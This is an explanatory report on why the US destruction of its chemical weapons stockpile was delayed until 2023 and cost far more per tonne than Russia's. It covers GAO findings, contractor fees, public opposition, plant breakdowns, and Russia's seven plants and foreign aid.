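Waiting prolonged the risk of an accident in storage. But the army weakened the case for urgency when it estimated in the mid-1990s that the stockpile would remain reasonably stable until 2013. People who distrusted incinerators could fairly ask why the country could not spend a few more years on another way to destroy the weapons.

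### Preparing the neighbours

The army also had to prepare communities for a leak or explosion, so in 1988 it set up an emergency preparedness programme, which it ran with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In 1997, Hinton found that states and local communities still lacked critical items, including warning systems, decontamination units and protective equipment. By then the estimated cost of the preparations had grown ninefold. He attributed the increase mainly to the ten-year delay to the destruction programme, which kept the emergency arrangements running longer, and to poor financial management.

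Poor emergency preparation in the surrounding area delayed the start of operations at Anniston. Staff had finished testing the plant in January 2003, but members of Congress were concerned that the area was not ready for an accident. Before starting, the army agreed to pressurise schools and community buildings within 12 miles to keep contaminated air out. It also agreed to arrange protection for people who could not follow emergency instructions on their own, such as disabled residents and unattended children. GAO had reported problems with Alabama's preparations as early as 1996.

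Anniston's needs delayed other sites too. In fiscal year 2002 the Defense Department redirected $40.5 million of programme money to extra protective equipment for the community there. The army took $14.9 million of this from Pine Bluff, where construction and testing were then delayed by a year. Programme officials told GAO that the delay would eventually cost $90 million. Most of the rest came from the budget for closing the Johnston Atoll plant.

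### Breakdowns and accidents

A 1988 law barred the army from testing plants on the mainland until it had completed trials on Johnston Atoll. This was sensible because the design was untried, but it meant that trouble on the atoll could delay every other plant.

The army wanted the plant to destroy 24 M55 rockets an hour, averaged over a month. According to GAO, it averaged seven during the first tests, from July 1990 to February 1991, and 13 in its best month. Unscheduled shutdowns lasted 900 hours in total. Molten aluminium from the rockets hardened with fibreglass residue on a conveyor belt and jammed it, shutting the plant for 248 of those hours. Furnace bolts also stretched and broke, salt and rust clogged the pollution controls, and pieces of munition stuck in the safety gates. Then an allegation of defective welds stopped testing for six months.

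Some of these faults had not shown up earlier because the army's pilot plant in Utah ran too slowly and the preliminary tests on Johnston Atoll did not use live agent. The army fixed many of them, and the Secretary of Defense certified the trials as successful in August 1993. Tooele started three years later.

Old munitions caused further surprises. Some rockets caught fire during processing at Umatilla. At Tooele, the army knew that some of its mustard agent was contaminated with mercury, but did not discover the full extent of the contamination in time to modify the plant. This extended the planned schedule by 12 months.

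Tooele also had the most serious stoppage in the GAO reports. In July 2002 a worker came into contact with nerve agent during routine maintenance. Investigators found that some safety procedures were inadequate and that staff had not followed others. The plant did not resume destroying agent until March 2003.

### Changes of management

In 2003 GAO described the programme as in turmoil. Oversight had moved three times between the army and the Defense Department in two decades, and three times between assistant secretaries within the army. Five people had held the post of deputy assistant secretary for chemical demilitarisation since December 2001. The programme manager's job was vacant for almost a year, and the person who filled it resigned after four months.

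New officials dropped initiatives and sometimes broke promises made by their predecessors. In one case, communities requested emergency equipment because an official had said he would support the requests, but his successor did not. GAO also found that the programme had neither an overall strategy nor a working system for anticipating risks. One Defense Department official called the programme's approach "crisis management".

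This is good evidence of confusion, but GAO did not show how many months of delay the turnover caused. When it estimated the cost of the delays between 2001 and March 2003, it attributed $116 million to funding shortages, $75 million to the Tooele accident and $65 million to environmental permits. The management problems may have made all of these worse, but it is hard to say by how much.

The contracts gave companies little reason to hurry. The government reimbursed their allowable costs, because nobody could specify in advance what handling decaying munitions would involve. It also paid award fees, mostly for performance on safety, environmental compliance and general management. Between 2003 and 2006 the contractors at the five sites that were operating or preparing to operate collected $94 million of a possible $112 million in award fees, although every site had missed its original production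 schedule. Army officials acknowledged that the fees had kept safety standards high but had not controlled delays or costs. The army did not restore the schedule as a separate measure of performance until 2006.

Blaming the contractors for most of the delay would be unfair. Officials estimated that in a typical year about 25 per cent of problems were clearly outside a contractor's control, 10 per cent were clearly within it, and the other 65 per cent fell in between.

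### Which causes did GAO weight most?

GAO's explanation for the delays changed as the programme moved from building plants to running them. GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997) identified disagreement over the destruction method as the main problem. It concluded that cost and schedule depended largely on whether states and local communities accepted the army's proposal, and that the army could not predict either accurately until they did.

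By 2004 more plants were running, and GAO put more weight on their speed. In *Chemical Weapons*, testimony to Congress by another GAO official, Decker (2004) attributed schedule slips mainly to destruction rates that were lower than planned. GAO reached the same conclusion in 2007, explaining that the schedules used from 2001 to 2003 took their processing rates from the five best weeks at Johnston Atoll and Tooele. Planners assumed that newer plants of similar design could sustain those rates because staff would have years of experience. The plants could reach those rates only for short periods, because agent drained slowly, machines jammed and permits limited processing speeds.

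Both explanations fit the dates. Disputes and permits explain much of the delay in opening Anniston, Umatilla and Pine Bluff, while slow processing explains more of the delay at Tooele. The causes overlap, because limits set by state regulators caused some of the slow processing.

### Speeding up the bulk agent

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the army worried that terrorists might attack the stored weapons. It could respond most easily at Aberdeen and Newport, which had simple bulk stocks. In 2002 the Defense Department approved a modified neutralisation process, which the army expected to cut the operating period from 20 months to six at Aberdeen and seven at Newport. With other changes, such as shipping the liquid waste elsewhere for treatment, the army hoped to finish both sites five years early, Aberdeen in 2003 and Newport in 2004.

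Neither site met the new target. Aberdeen started in April 2003 and was supposed to reach a peak of 12 containers a day, but it never exceeded two a day in its first two months. Some of the mustard had hardened inside the containers, so workers had to drain them and then clean out the residue in a second operation. By March 2004 they had drained 152 of 1,817 containers. Newport was delayed by construction problems and by opposition in Ohio and New Jersey, where the army had hoped to send the site's waste.

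Even so, the effort got the work done sooner. Aberdeen cleaned its last container in February 2006, two years ahead of the date set in 2001, and Newport finished more than a year ahead of the date set for it in 2001.

### Faster than forecast

The incinerators also improved. In 2004 the army stopped basing its schedules on its best weeks. Instead, it collected data on daily output, breakdowns and past accidents, simulated 5,000 possible schedules and used the median. The resulting 2005 estimates put the finish dates of the five remaining sites 62 to 80 months later than before.

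The plants soon began to beat these dates. Umatilla destroyed the last of its 91,442 sarin rockets in August 2006, a year early despite the fires. GAO calculated that the time saved across six sites was worth almost $1.3 billion, including projected savings at Newport. It also suggested that the new schedules had become too cautious to measure progress realistically.

In April 2006 the Defense Department predicted that it would have destroyed only 66 per cent of the stockpile by the deadline of 29 April 2012. A year later the army estimated, using a model, that Newport had a 98 per cent chance of finishing by that date, but that the chance was 19 per cent at Pine Bluff, 5 per cent at Anniston, 2 per cent at Umatilla and 1 per cent at Tooele.

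All five finished in time. The army took 17 years, from 1990 to 2007, to destroy the first half of the American stockpile, and a little over four years to destroy the next 40 per cent. It is not clear how much of the improvement came from experience and how much from new incentives, which included fees of up to $165 million per incineration site for finishing by or close to the treaty deadline. GAO could not judge the fees in 2007 because the army had not yet introduced them.

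Tooele finished its work in January 2012, three months before the final extended deadline. Destruction had not yet begun at Pueblo and Blue Grass, which held the remaining tenth.

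## Why did the last 10 per cent of the US stockpile take until 2023?

In September 1996, Congress responded to local opposition to incineration by setting up a separate programme to find other ways of destroying complete munitions. The programme, now called Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives (ACWA), later took over the stockpiles at Pueblo and Blue Grass. Pueblo held about 2,370 tonnes of mustard agent in some 780,000 artillery shells and mortar rounds. Blue Grass held only 475 tonnes, but its 101,764 munitions, most of them M55 rockets, contained three agents.

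Pueblo destroyed its last munition on 22 June 2023 and Blue Grass on 7 July. Both finished before 30 September 2023, the completion date the United States had given the OPCW. But ACWA had originally planned to finish at Pueblo in 2010.

### Choosing a method with the public

The 1996 law required the Defense Department to demonstrate at least two alternatives to incineration for "assembled" weapons, which contain explosives or propellant as well as agent. Neutralising the agent at Pueblo and Blue Grass would mean using machines to open hundreds of thousands of munitions and remove the explosives, a step that was unnecessary at Aberdeen and Newport.

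ACWA tested several technologies between 1997 and 2000. The Defense Department chose neutralisation for Pueblo in 2002 and for Blue Grass in 2003. Congress made ACWA responsible for building and running the two plants.

Residents took part mainly through citizens' advisory commissions appointed by the state governors. According to PEO ACWA, Kentucky's commission held public meetings for decades and had a separate board of community leaders with differing views on the project. These bodies could only advise, and the Defense Department made the final choice. But the two states issued the hazardous waste permits, which gave them power over how the plants operated.

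### Two decades of estimates

The first three rows of the table below are baselines, which are ACWA's official targets for cost and schedule, and the next three are later forecasts. The figures up to 2017 come from an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, *Chemical Demilitarization–Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Program* (2018). The later figures come from two annual reports to Congress, PEO ACWA's *Chemical Demilitarization-Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives* (2019) and the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022). All costs include closing the plants and are in 2011 dollars, which removes the effect of inflation.

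| Date of estimate | Cost of both plants | Pueblo to finish | Blue Grass to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2003 | $4.5 billion | April 2010 | No date set |
| April 2007 | $7.2 billion | November 2020 | October 2023 |
| March 2012 | $10.0 billion | November 2019 | September 2023 |
| June 2017 | $12.1 billion | March 2022 | December 2023 |
| December 2019 | $11.9 billion | June 2023 | December 2023 |
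| December 2022 | $12.8 billion | September 2023 | September 2023 |
| Actual | Closure continuing | 22 June 2023 | 7 July 2023 |

Press reports often gave higher figures for the same estimates because they included expected inflation. For example, an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado reported an increase from $8 billion to $10.6 billion. The $10.6 billion is the 2012 baseline of $10.0 billion expressed in then-year dollars.

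The plans already included most of the delay by 2007. Blue Grass finished three months ahead of the 2007 schedule, and Pueblo about two and a half years behind it. The 2003 plan was far less realistic. It gave Pueblo one year to destroy its whole stockpile, which would have meant destroying more than 2,100 munitions a day. The main plant averaged 345 a day in the last three months of 2019, after extensive improvements.

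The Department of Defense Inspector General attributed the first big cost increase, which ACWA reported in 2006, to immature designs, changes based on experience at other plants, and unstable funding. Pueblo's budget, for example, fell from $136.5 million in fiscal year 2005 to $2.6 million in 2006, then rose to $147.3 million in 2007.

The second cost increase, in 2010, came mainly from how the programme accounted for the risks of large projects using new processes and dangerous materials. Plans to use more explosive destruction equipment and to run the plants around the clock also contributed.

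Congress tried to speed up the work. In its defence appropriations act for 2008, it required the Defense Department to destroy the whole stockpile by the end of 2017, almost six years before Blue Grass was due to finish under the 2007 baseline. In 2015 it moved the deadline to the end of 2023.

### Building and testing the plants

Workers broke ground at Pueblo in 2004, but the main plant did not destroy its first shell until September 2016. At Blue Grass, they broke ground in 2006, and the main plant started in January 2020. Construction and testing took nearly two thirds of the time from groundbreaking to the destruction of the last weapon at Pueblo, and about four fifths at Blue Grass.

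The equipment caused part of the delay. Both plants used first-of-a-kind technology that the contractors had never operated with live agent. The neutralisation plants were also more complex in materials and labour than the earlier incinerators.

Some of the delays had more ordinary causes. At Pueblo, the site manager declared the building for processing agent substantially complete in 2010, but its roof leaked repeatedly until the contractor recoated all of it in 2015. The repairs cost an estimated $1 million to $3 million. Blue Grass had a building for supercritical water oxidation, the planned second treatment for the plant's liquid waste. The contractor relied on a subcontractor's inspections of the welds there, and many of the welds were defective. Fixing them cost about $20 million, of which the government planned to recover $1 million. In August 2020, PEO ACWA decided not to use the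 system and to ship the waste off site instead.

The audit also criticised how the government paid the contractors. Officials declared construction substantially complete with 1,541 tasks outstanding at Pueblo and 1,120 at Blue Grass, and paid $11 million in incentive fees for reaching this stage. Pueblo's contractor needed another 574 days to finish its tasks. Blue Grass's contractor received a separate $15 million incentive for potential savings of $14.1 million.

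By June 2017 the two contractors had earned a total of $346 million in fees, although the auditors projected their contracts would run $653.9 million over budget. After the government switched to award fees, cost and schedule each counted for 15 per cent of a contractor's score. Safety, environmental performance and management made up the rest, so a contractor could fail on both cost and schedule and still earn a fee.

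PEO ACWA rejected some of these criticisms, arguing that under contracts that reimburse a company's costs, the government normally pays for corrections too. The Department of Defense Inspector General replied that the contracts also included a clause requiring the contractor to correct faulty construction free of charge. PEO ACWA also pointed to its safety record, and the auditors agreed that the programme had met its safety and environmental requirements. At the time, however, only Pueblo was handling agent, and its main plant had been running for less than a year.

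The auditors noted that the Defense Department was unlikely to end the programme over delays or overspending, because the Convention required the United States to destroy the weapons. This made strong financial incentives especially important. Congress had authorised up to $330 million in bonuses for finishing the two plants' work on time and within cost, but more than ten years later PEO ACWA still had no approved plan for using the money. It eventually wrote the bonuses into both contracts.

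### Breakdowns and old munitions

In September 2017, a year after Pueblo's main plant started, PEO ACWA stopped it because of safety problems and equipment failures. The plant had been processing only about 120 shells a day. It restarted nine months later, in June 2018, and the contractor then forecast that it would not finish until August 2027.

PEO ACWA repaired and redesigned machinery in the main plant and gave the plant manager clearer authority over engineering, spare parts and waste. It also ordered three static detonation chambers to take over some of the work. Since 2015, Pueblo had used a separate explosive system for munitions that its automated machinery could not easily handle.

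The chambers needed permits, and Colorado's regulators decided to treat them as incinerators. According to PEO ACWA, regulators in Kentucky, Texas and Alabama had classified similar equipment differently. PEO ACWA expected Colorado's stricter classification to limit how fast the chambers could run.

Workers finished building the chambers in July 2020, but the first test with live agent did not begin until February 2022. Each chamber could in theory destroy 12 mortar rounds an hour. The state allowed six during the tests and then only three, with one chamber running at a time. By December 2022 all three chambers could run together at four rounds an hour each.

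Because of these limits, Pueblo still had roughly 72,000 mortar rounds to destroy at the start of 2023. At its recent average of 186 a day, the work would have continued into 2024. To finish on 22 June, it had to average more than 400 a day. The main plant had started to help in December 2022, using new machines that sucked the mustard agent out of the rounds instead of cutting them open.

At Blue Grass, the condition of the weapons caused more of the trouble. PEO ACWA had decided in 2013 to add a detonation chamber for the mustard shells, but the shells were in worse condition than expected and wore out the chamber's seals. Destroying them all took from June 2019 to September 2021, at an average of fewer than 20 a day.

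The sarin rockets were also deteriorating. Scans found corrosion, cracked explosive charges and rockets that no longer had the right dimensions. The plant needed to destroy 124 rockets a day to meet the September 2023 deadline. It averaged only 38 in the first weeks of the sarin campaign in 2022, but reached about 130 after a short stop for improvements. PEO ACWA bought a larger detonation chamber, partly for rockets that were too risky to put through the main plant.

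In a Defense Department article published by Joint Base San Antonio, the official Kingston Reif called the programme's turnaround "a major acquisition success story". He credited Michael Abaie, who took over in 2018, and Abaie's work with state officials, scientists and local communities. Pueblo finished about four years earlier than the 2018 forecast, but still 13 years after the date in the 2003 baseline.

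### What did each tonne cost?

The Department of Defense estimated in December 2022 that the two plants would cost $14.3 billion in then-year dollars. They destroyed 3,136 short tons of agent, or about 2,845 tonnes, so destroying each tonne cost about $5 million. The table compares this with the Department of Defense Inspector General's figure of $15.4 billion for the seven earlier sites.

| Site | Agent tonnes | Cost | Cost per tonne |
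|---|---|---|---|
| Pueblo | 2,370 | $6.9 billion | $2.9 million |
| Blue Grass | 475 | $7.4 billion | $15.6 million |
| Pueblo and Blue Grass together | 2,845 | $14.3 billion | $5.0 million |
| Seven earlier sites | 25,710 | $15.4 billion | $0.6 million |

On these figures, the last tenth cost over eight times as much per tonne as the rest. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the army spent much of the money for the earlier sites in the 1990s and 2000s, when prices were lower. The figure for those sites also runs only to January 2012, before the army had finished closing them, while the estimate for the last two plants, Pueblo and Blue Grass, includes closure.

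The cost per tonne also depends heavily on how much agent each site held. Blue Grass cost slightly more than Pueblo, though it destroyed only a fifth as much agent. Much of a plant's cost is fixed, and Blue Grass had to handle several types of munition and agent. Each plant employed more than 1,500 people at its peak.

Comparing the cost of whole plants gives a smaller gap. Alabama Public Radio reported that the Pentagon spent $10.2 billion on burning chemical weapons in four states and expected to spend another $1.3 billion on demolishing the incinerators. That comes to about $2.9 billion per site. Pueblo and Blue Grass, the last two sites, cost $7.1 billion each, about two and a half times as much before allowing for inflation. Some of the difference probably comes from neutralisation itself, but the roof, the welds and the long delays also contributed.

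### The total for the United States

The official figures for the two groups of sites add up to $29.7 billion. This is the best-supported total for destroying the stockpile at all nine sites, although it combines spending over more than three decades and includes an estimate for work that had not yet been done.

The whole chemical weapons programme cost more, though the total is less certain. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) put it at around $40 billion, citing John Isaacs of the Council for a Livable World, which campaigns against weapons of mass destruction. Task & Purpose, a military news site, gave the New York Times' figure of $42 billion. The extra $10 billion or so presumably covers the rest of the programme, such as emergency preparedness and work outside the stockpile.

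A total cost of $40 billion is plausible. In 2005 the army estimated that the whole programme would cost $32 billion. The estimate for Pueblo and Blue Grass has since risen by $5.6 billion from the 2007 baseline, or $8.3 billion from the 2003 one. Adding the smaller increase to the army's estimate gives roughly $38 billion, and adding the larger gives roughly $40 billion.

### Paying to close the plants

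Closing a plant involves disposing of its remaining waste, decontaminating the equipment and demolishing the buildings where it handled agent. Colorado's regulators approved Pueblo's closure plan in March 2024, nine months after the plant destroyed its last munition. In 2025 workers decontaminated Pueblo's three detonation chambers and sent them to army organisations in Alabama and Maryland for reuse, according to PEO ACWA's *Pueblo Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026).

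When destruction ended in July 2023, officials expected closure to take two more years and cost $2.5 billion. The $2.5 billion was probably part of the $14.3 billion estimate, about $3.1 billion of which was still unspent at the end of 2022. Closure is now due to last into fiscal year 2028, so the final cost could be higher.

The government was still releasing money for the work in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, according to budget records in OpenOMB's *Chemical Agents and Munitions Destruction, Defense Account*. The same account appears in the *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) from the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). The account also pays for chemical weapons work outside ACWA, so not all of this money is for closing the two plants.

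### Did public consent cost a decade?

Anniston, Umatilla and Pine Bluff also faced opposition to incineration, but they kept their incinerators and finished in 2010 or 2011. On the same timetable, Pueblo and Blue Grass would have finished about 12 years earlier. The Department of Defense's budget document *Chemical Agents and Munitions Destruction* (2006) also attributes delays in building plants to community concerns, despite the programme's excellent safety record.

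But the search for a method that the public would accept took only six or seven years, from 1996 to 2002 at Pueblo and to early 2003 at Blue Grass. Just afterwards, the Defense Department still expected to finish Pueblo in 2010, two years before the final extended deadline. The other 13 years of delay at Pueblo came after the choice of method. Public opposition contributed indirectly to that delay, because it led to a method that needed untested equipment, and state permits later slowed the detonation chambers. Public opposition does not explain the leaking roof or the near-total loss of funding in 2006.

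Defenders of the process can argue that the army had no quicker option, given the transport ban and the suspension of incinerator planning at both sites. Building the incinerators anyway would have required Congress to reverse its decision, and opponents could still have fought the state permits.

It is harder to show that incinerators at Pueblo and Blue Grass would have been blocked until after 2023. Alabama, Oregon and Arkansas accepted incinerators, which opened seven to nine years late. Opposition in Kentucky or Colorado might have lasted longer, but it would have had to delay the plants by many more years for incineration to finish after 2023. Getting public consent therefore probably did delay destruction, though by less than a decade on its own. The army might have lost less time if it had sought agreement on a method in the 1980s, before committing to incineration.

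## How did Russia start later and finish earlier?

Russia declared 39,967 tonnes of chemical agent, over 11,000 more than the original American stockpile. It opened its first destruction plant in December 2002, twelve years after the US army began burning weapons on Johnston Atoll. It destroyed its last declared munition on 27 September 2017, almost six years before the United States did.

Russia was behind the United States for most of that time. It had destroyed half its stockpile by mid-2011, according to Walker, while the United States reached about 90 per cent in January 2012. Russia had reached 92 per cent by October 2015, according to Interfax's *Chemical warfare agents scrapped at Maradykovsky plant in Kirov region* (2015). It then destroyed the rest in less than two years, while the United States took eleven and a half years to destroy its last tenth.

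### A programme without money

The Russian government adopted a destruction programme in 1996 and ratified the Convention in November 1997, then did very little for three years. *Russia's New Plan For Chemical Weapons Destruction* (Tucker, 2001) attributes the delay to the financial crisis of August 1998, which forced Russia to devalue the rouble, and to infighting between the defence ministry, the finance ministry and a presidential committee, which shared responsibility for the programme.

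Officials expected the work to cost about $7 billion. Russia could not afford that without foreign money, and foreign governments were unwilling to give much until Russia committed its own money. Russia spent about $16 million in 2000, or about 0.2% of the expected cost, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006), an audit of American aid to the programme.

In April 2000 Russia missed the Convention's first milestone, the destruction of 1 per cent of its Category 1 weapons, and received a two-year extension. When the extension ran out in April 2002, on the day the 20 per cent milestone fell due, Russia still had no plant that could destroy Category 1 weapons. It had begun destroying only shells filled with phosgene, a Category 2 agent. Russia had also failed to reimburse the OPCW for inspecting its depots and former factories, which contributed to a budget crisis at the organisation.

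By then the programme had begun to recover. In 1999 the government set up the civilian Russian Munitions Agency, which took over management from the military. Its head, Zinoviy Pak, overcame some of the defence ministry's resistance by giving senior officers jobs in the agency. American aid officials told Tucker that attitudes on the Russian side had changed completely. The 2001 budget was about $106 million, six times the previous year's. Pak still called uncertain funding "Problem No. 1" in The Moscow Times' *Funds Lacking for Chemical Disarmament*. Spending rose to almost $400 million in 2005, and the government planned more than $640 million for 2006.

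The plan changed twice. The 1996 version provided for a plant at each of the seven depots. Brugger reported in *Russia Approves New Chemical Weapons Destruction Plan* that the government cut the number of full plants to three in July 2001, hoping to save 30 to 50 per cent of the cost. The shells stored at Kizner would have to go more than 500 miles by rail to Shchuchye. Tucker pointed out that the track might need repairs first and that two regions, Tatarstan and Bashkortostan, had banned chemical weapons from crossing their territory. In October 2005 the government approved a third plan, which went back to seven plants, one for each depot, as in the United States.

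### The seven plants

The tonnages below come from GAO and add up to about 40,000. Most of the years come from Interfax, which says Kambarka opened in 2006, though GAO says it opened in December 2005.

| Plant | Contents | Agent tonnes | Opened | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorny | Blister agents in bulk tanks | 1,120 | December 2002 | December 2005 |
| Kambarka | Blister agents in bulk tanks | 6,360 | December 2005 | 2009 |
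| Maradykovsky | Nerve agents in large air-dropped munitions | 6,960 | September 2006 | 2015 |
| Leonidovka | Nerve agents in large air-dropped munitions | 6,960 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Shchuchye | Nerve agents in shells and warheads | 5,440 | 2009 | 2015 |
| Pochep | Nerve agents in large air-dropped munitions | 7,520 | 2010 | 2015 |
| Kizner | Nerve agents in shells and warheads | 5,640 | 2013 | September 2017 |

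Blister agents, such as mustard and lewisite, made up about a fifth of the stockpile. They were the easiest to destroy because they were stored in large tanks, some holding 80 tonnes, with no munitions to take apart. The nerve agents were sarin, soman and a Russian variant of VX.

Russia destroyed about 4.4 million munitions, according to Interfax's *About 4.4 mln chemical munitions destroyed in Russia over 15 years*. About 4.1 million were at Shchuchye and Kizner, which together held only 28 per cent of the agent. The 40,822 air-dropped munitions at Maradykovsky each contained about 170 kilograms of agent, while a typical shell at Shchuchye contained less than three kilograms. Because the Convention's milestones are percentages of total agent weight, destroying one of the Maradykovsky munitions counted as much as destroying about 60 Shchuchye shells.

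Russia therefore gave priority to the large munitions, as GAO reported in 2006. This was a sensible way to catch up with the timetable, but it left the most easily stolen weapons until later. Senator Richard Lugar, a sponsor of American aid, warned that three of the smallest shells would fit in a briefcase. A US inspection of Shchuchye in 1994 had found minimal security and no accurate inventory. The United States later spent $20 million on fences, lighting, surveillance and guard training at Shchuchye and Kizner.

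### Neutralising agent inside the bomb

Russia neutralised its agents in a first stage and treated the resulting liquid in a second. During the 1994 visit, an American official offered to build an incinerator at Shchuchye, but Russian officers and members of parliament refused, partly because of the controversy over emissions.

Tucker describes the process planned for the shells at Shchuchye. Machines would drill into each shell and drain it, and a furnace would decontaminate the metal. Workers would mix the agent with neutralising chemicals, tripling the volume of liquid, and recover some of the solvent. In the second stage they would mix the remaining liquid with bitumen, a tar-like substance, heat it and pour it into steel drums, where it would set like asphalt. The drums would go into a sealed concrete bunker, with monitoring to protect the groundwater that local people drank.

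For some of the larger munitions, Russia used the casing as the reaction vessel. A Russian patent, *Method of Destruction of Chemical Ammunition, Equipped with Phosphoroorganic Chemical Agents* (2009), describes the steps for munitions with a threaded filling hole. Workers open the plug, add a reagent that breaks down nerve agent, reseal the munition and store it while the reaction runs.

A plant that drains munitions first can work only as fast as its draining machines and reactors. Treating the agent inside the bombs removed this bottleneck, because thousands of resealed bombs could react in storage at the same time. Russia also counted the agent as destroyed after this first stage, before the second treatment.

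By March 2006 Russia had destroyed 1,158 tonnes, about 3 per cent of its stockpile. By April 2007 it reported having destroyed 20 per cent, or about 8,000 tonnes. Gorny was already empty, so almost all the increase came from Kambarka and Maradykovsky. Even if Kambarka had neutralised its entire stock by then, Maradykovsky would have had to destroy about 500 tonnes in its first eight months. Kambarka did not finish until 2009, so Maradykovsky probably destroyed much more than that. By comparison, the largest American plant, Tooele, averaged about 800 tonnes a year.

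However, in-casing neutralisation does not explain the speed of the final phase. At Kizner, machines drilled and drained the shells, yet the plant averaged more than 1,500 munitions a day over nearly four years. Pueblo's main plant, which also opened artillery shells by machine, processed 345 a day in late 2019.

The most likely reason Russia finished earlier is that most of its shells contained no explosives. Green Cross (2017), an environmental group that worked with communities near the Russian depots, considered this the main reason Russia destroyed its stockpile faster than the United States. According to Tucker, Russia stored the shells and most of the warheads at Shchuchye separately from their bursting charges. An undisclosed number of missile warheads there contained small explosive charges, but Russian plants generally didn't have to take apart anything like the American M55 rocket.

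Russia also spent less time testing its plants. It tested and prepared Kambarka in six to nine months, while the same stage took 16 to 18 months under American procedures. The comparison is imperfect because Kambarka handled only bulk agent, but American officials thought the Russian approach promising enough to consider it for Shchuchye.

### Who paid for what

American help began with the Nunn-Lugar amendment of November 1991, which let the Defense Department spend money on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The effort became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. Other governments joined, especially after the G8 countries set up a global partnership for such work in 2002. GAO listed what each donor had committed to chemical weapons destruction by April 2006:

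| Donor | Commitment | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1,039 million | Building the plant at Shchuchye |
| Italy | $440 million | Building the plant at Pochep; a gas pipeline at Shchuchye |
| Germany | $234 million | Equipment for Gorny and Kambarka |
| United Kingdom | $141 million | Infrastructure at Shchuchye and equipment for a second destruction building there |
| Canada | $89 million | A railway and other infrastructure at Shchuchye; equipment for the second building |
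| Thirteen others | $45 million | Mainly infrastructure and equipment at Shchuchye |

Foreign donors committed a total of $1,988 million, though this figure does not measure what they paid. The smallest donors included New Zealand, which helped pay for an electrical substation, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation that gave $1 million for a railway bridge. Walker estimates foreign funding over the whole programme at $2–3 billion.

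Germany's money produced results soonest. It paid for equipment at the two plants for bulk agent, where Russia did all its destruction up to March 2006. The United States committed over four times as much to a plant that opened only in 2009 and was to handle about 14 per cent of the stockpile.

### The freeze at Shchuchye

The United States agreed in 1996 to contribute $888 million over ten years to chemical weapons destruction at Shchuchye. In 1999, GAO described the planned plant there as a pilot that would also speed up destruction at other depots by giving them a proven technology. The Defense Department then expected the plant to cost about $750 million and start operating in 2006.

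Congress removed the construction money from the budgets for 2000 and 2001. Some members argued that the shells threatened Russia's environment more than American security. Others wanted Russia and other countries to pay more first. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* also recounts a broader objection to Nunn-Lugar aid, dating from 1991, that it would free Russian money for new weapons.

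Congress then set conditions for any future money. The Secretary of Defense had to certify, among other things, that Russia had declared its entire stockpile, that it would spend at least $25 million a year on destruction and that it had a practical plan. Congress also wanted Russia to destroy all its nerve agent at a single site, although Russia stored the agent at five.

In June 2001 more than 100 diplomats and officials gathered in a field outside Shchuchye for a planned groundbreaking ceremony. There was no money to start building, so they gave speeches and raised the donors' flags instead.

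The Pentagon could not certify that Russia met the conditions. *U.S. Funds Released for Shchuch'ye* (Kucia, 2002) describes how the deadlock ended in October 2002, when President George W. Bush signed a law that let him waive the conditions for the money withheld since 2000. Construction began in March 2003, two years late. The conditions remained in force, so Bush had to waive them again in December 2003 and for 2006.

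Pressure from Congress may have helped. In its 2001 budget, Russia set aside the $25 million for Shchuchye that Congress had demanded, and a Russian official told Brugger that the plan to move Kizner's shells there was also a response to Congress. But Russia's spending was rising anyway, and Russia later abandoned the plan.

Other problems lasted longer than the freeze. The main Russian subcontractor went bankrupt in 2005 after an executive embezzled millions of dollars. Only one company then made a complete bid to finish the main destruction building. It asked for $310 million, while the Defense Department had budgeted $71 million and an independent analysis supported an estimate of $56 million. The American contractor, Parsons, cancelled the tender and started again. The delay cost more than $3 million a month.

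Russian bureaucracy added smaller delays. In 2004 the government dissolved the office that approved tax exemptions for imported equipment, which stopped American shipments for more than six months. Most American staff had to leave the country every six months to renew their visas, which had cost about $3 million by late 2005. Parsons' accounts were also unreliable. GAO found that the company's progress reports had left out almost $29 million of costs in five months.

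The freeze probably did not delay the end of the Russian programme by much. Shchuchye finished in 2015, two years before Kizner, and Russia responded to the delays by starting work at other sites. Opening the Shchuchye pilot plant earlier might still have helped Kizner, which had similar shells and could have learned from it. The two-year delay mattered more to the people living beside Shchuchye's 1.9 million poorly guarded shells.

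### What Russia spent

Mikhail Babich, who chaired the state commission on chemical disarmament, told President Vladimir Putin in March 2017 that Russia had spent over 330 billion roubles, according to Interfax's *Russia spends over 330 bln rubles to scrap chemical weapons* (2017). That is about twice the 160 billion roubles in the 2005 plan, though high inflation presumably explains a good part of the increase.

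The dollar equivalent depends heavily on the exchange rate. GAO converted the 2005 plan at about 28.6 roubles to the dollar, while the Russian news agency TASS used about 66 in 2016, after the rouble had collapsed. 330 billion roubles is worth $11.5 billion at the first rate and $5.0 billion at the second. The second rate probably explains why Russian state media put the total at more than $5 billion, a figure that *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) repeats.

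The higher figure better reflects what the programme cost at the time. Russia had probably spent most of the money before the rouble collapsed in late 2014, because it had opened all seven plants by 2013.

| Programme | Cost | Agent tonnes | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's own spending, at 66 roubles to the dollar | $5.0 billion | 39,967 | $0.13 million |
| Russia's own spending, at 28.6 roubles to the dollar | $11.5 billion | 39,967 | $0.29 million |
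| The $11.5 billion plus foreign aid of $2–3 billion | $13.5–14.5 billion | 39,967 | $0.34–0.36 million |
| United States, all nine sites | $29.7 billion | 28,555 | $1.04 million |

Including foreign aid, Russia's programme therefore cost about a third as much per tonne as the American one. Donors paid between 15 and 21 per cent of the Russian total at the higher exchange rate, so Russia paid most of the bill itself. Walker writes that foreign money largely funded the construction of the plants, which may be true of some sites. Foreign aid mattered most in the early years, when Russia was spending little. It declined towards the end of the 2000s as the Russian economy grew, according to *Russia & Chemical Weapons Destruction*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA.

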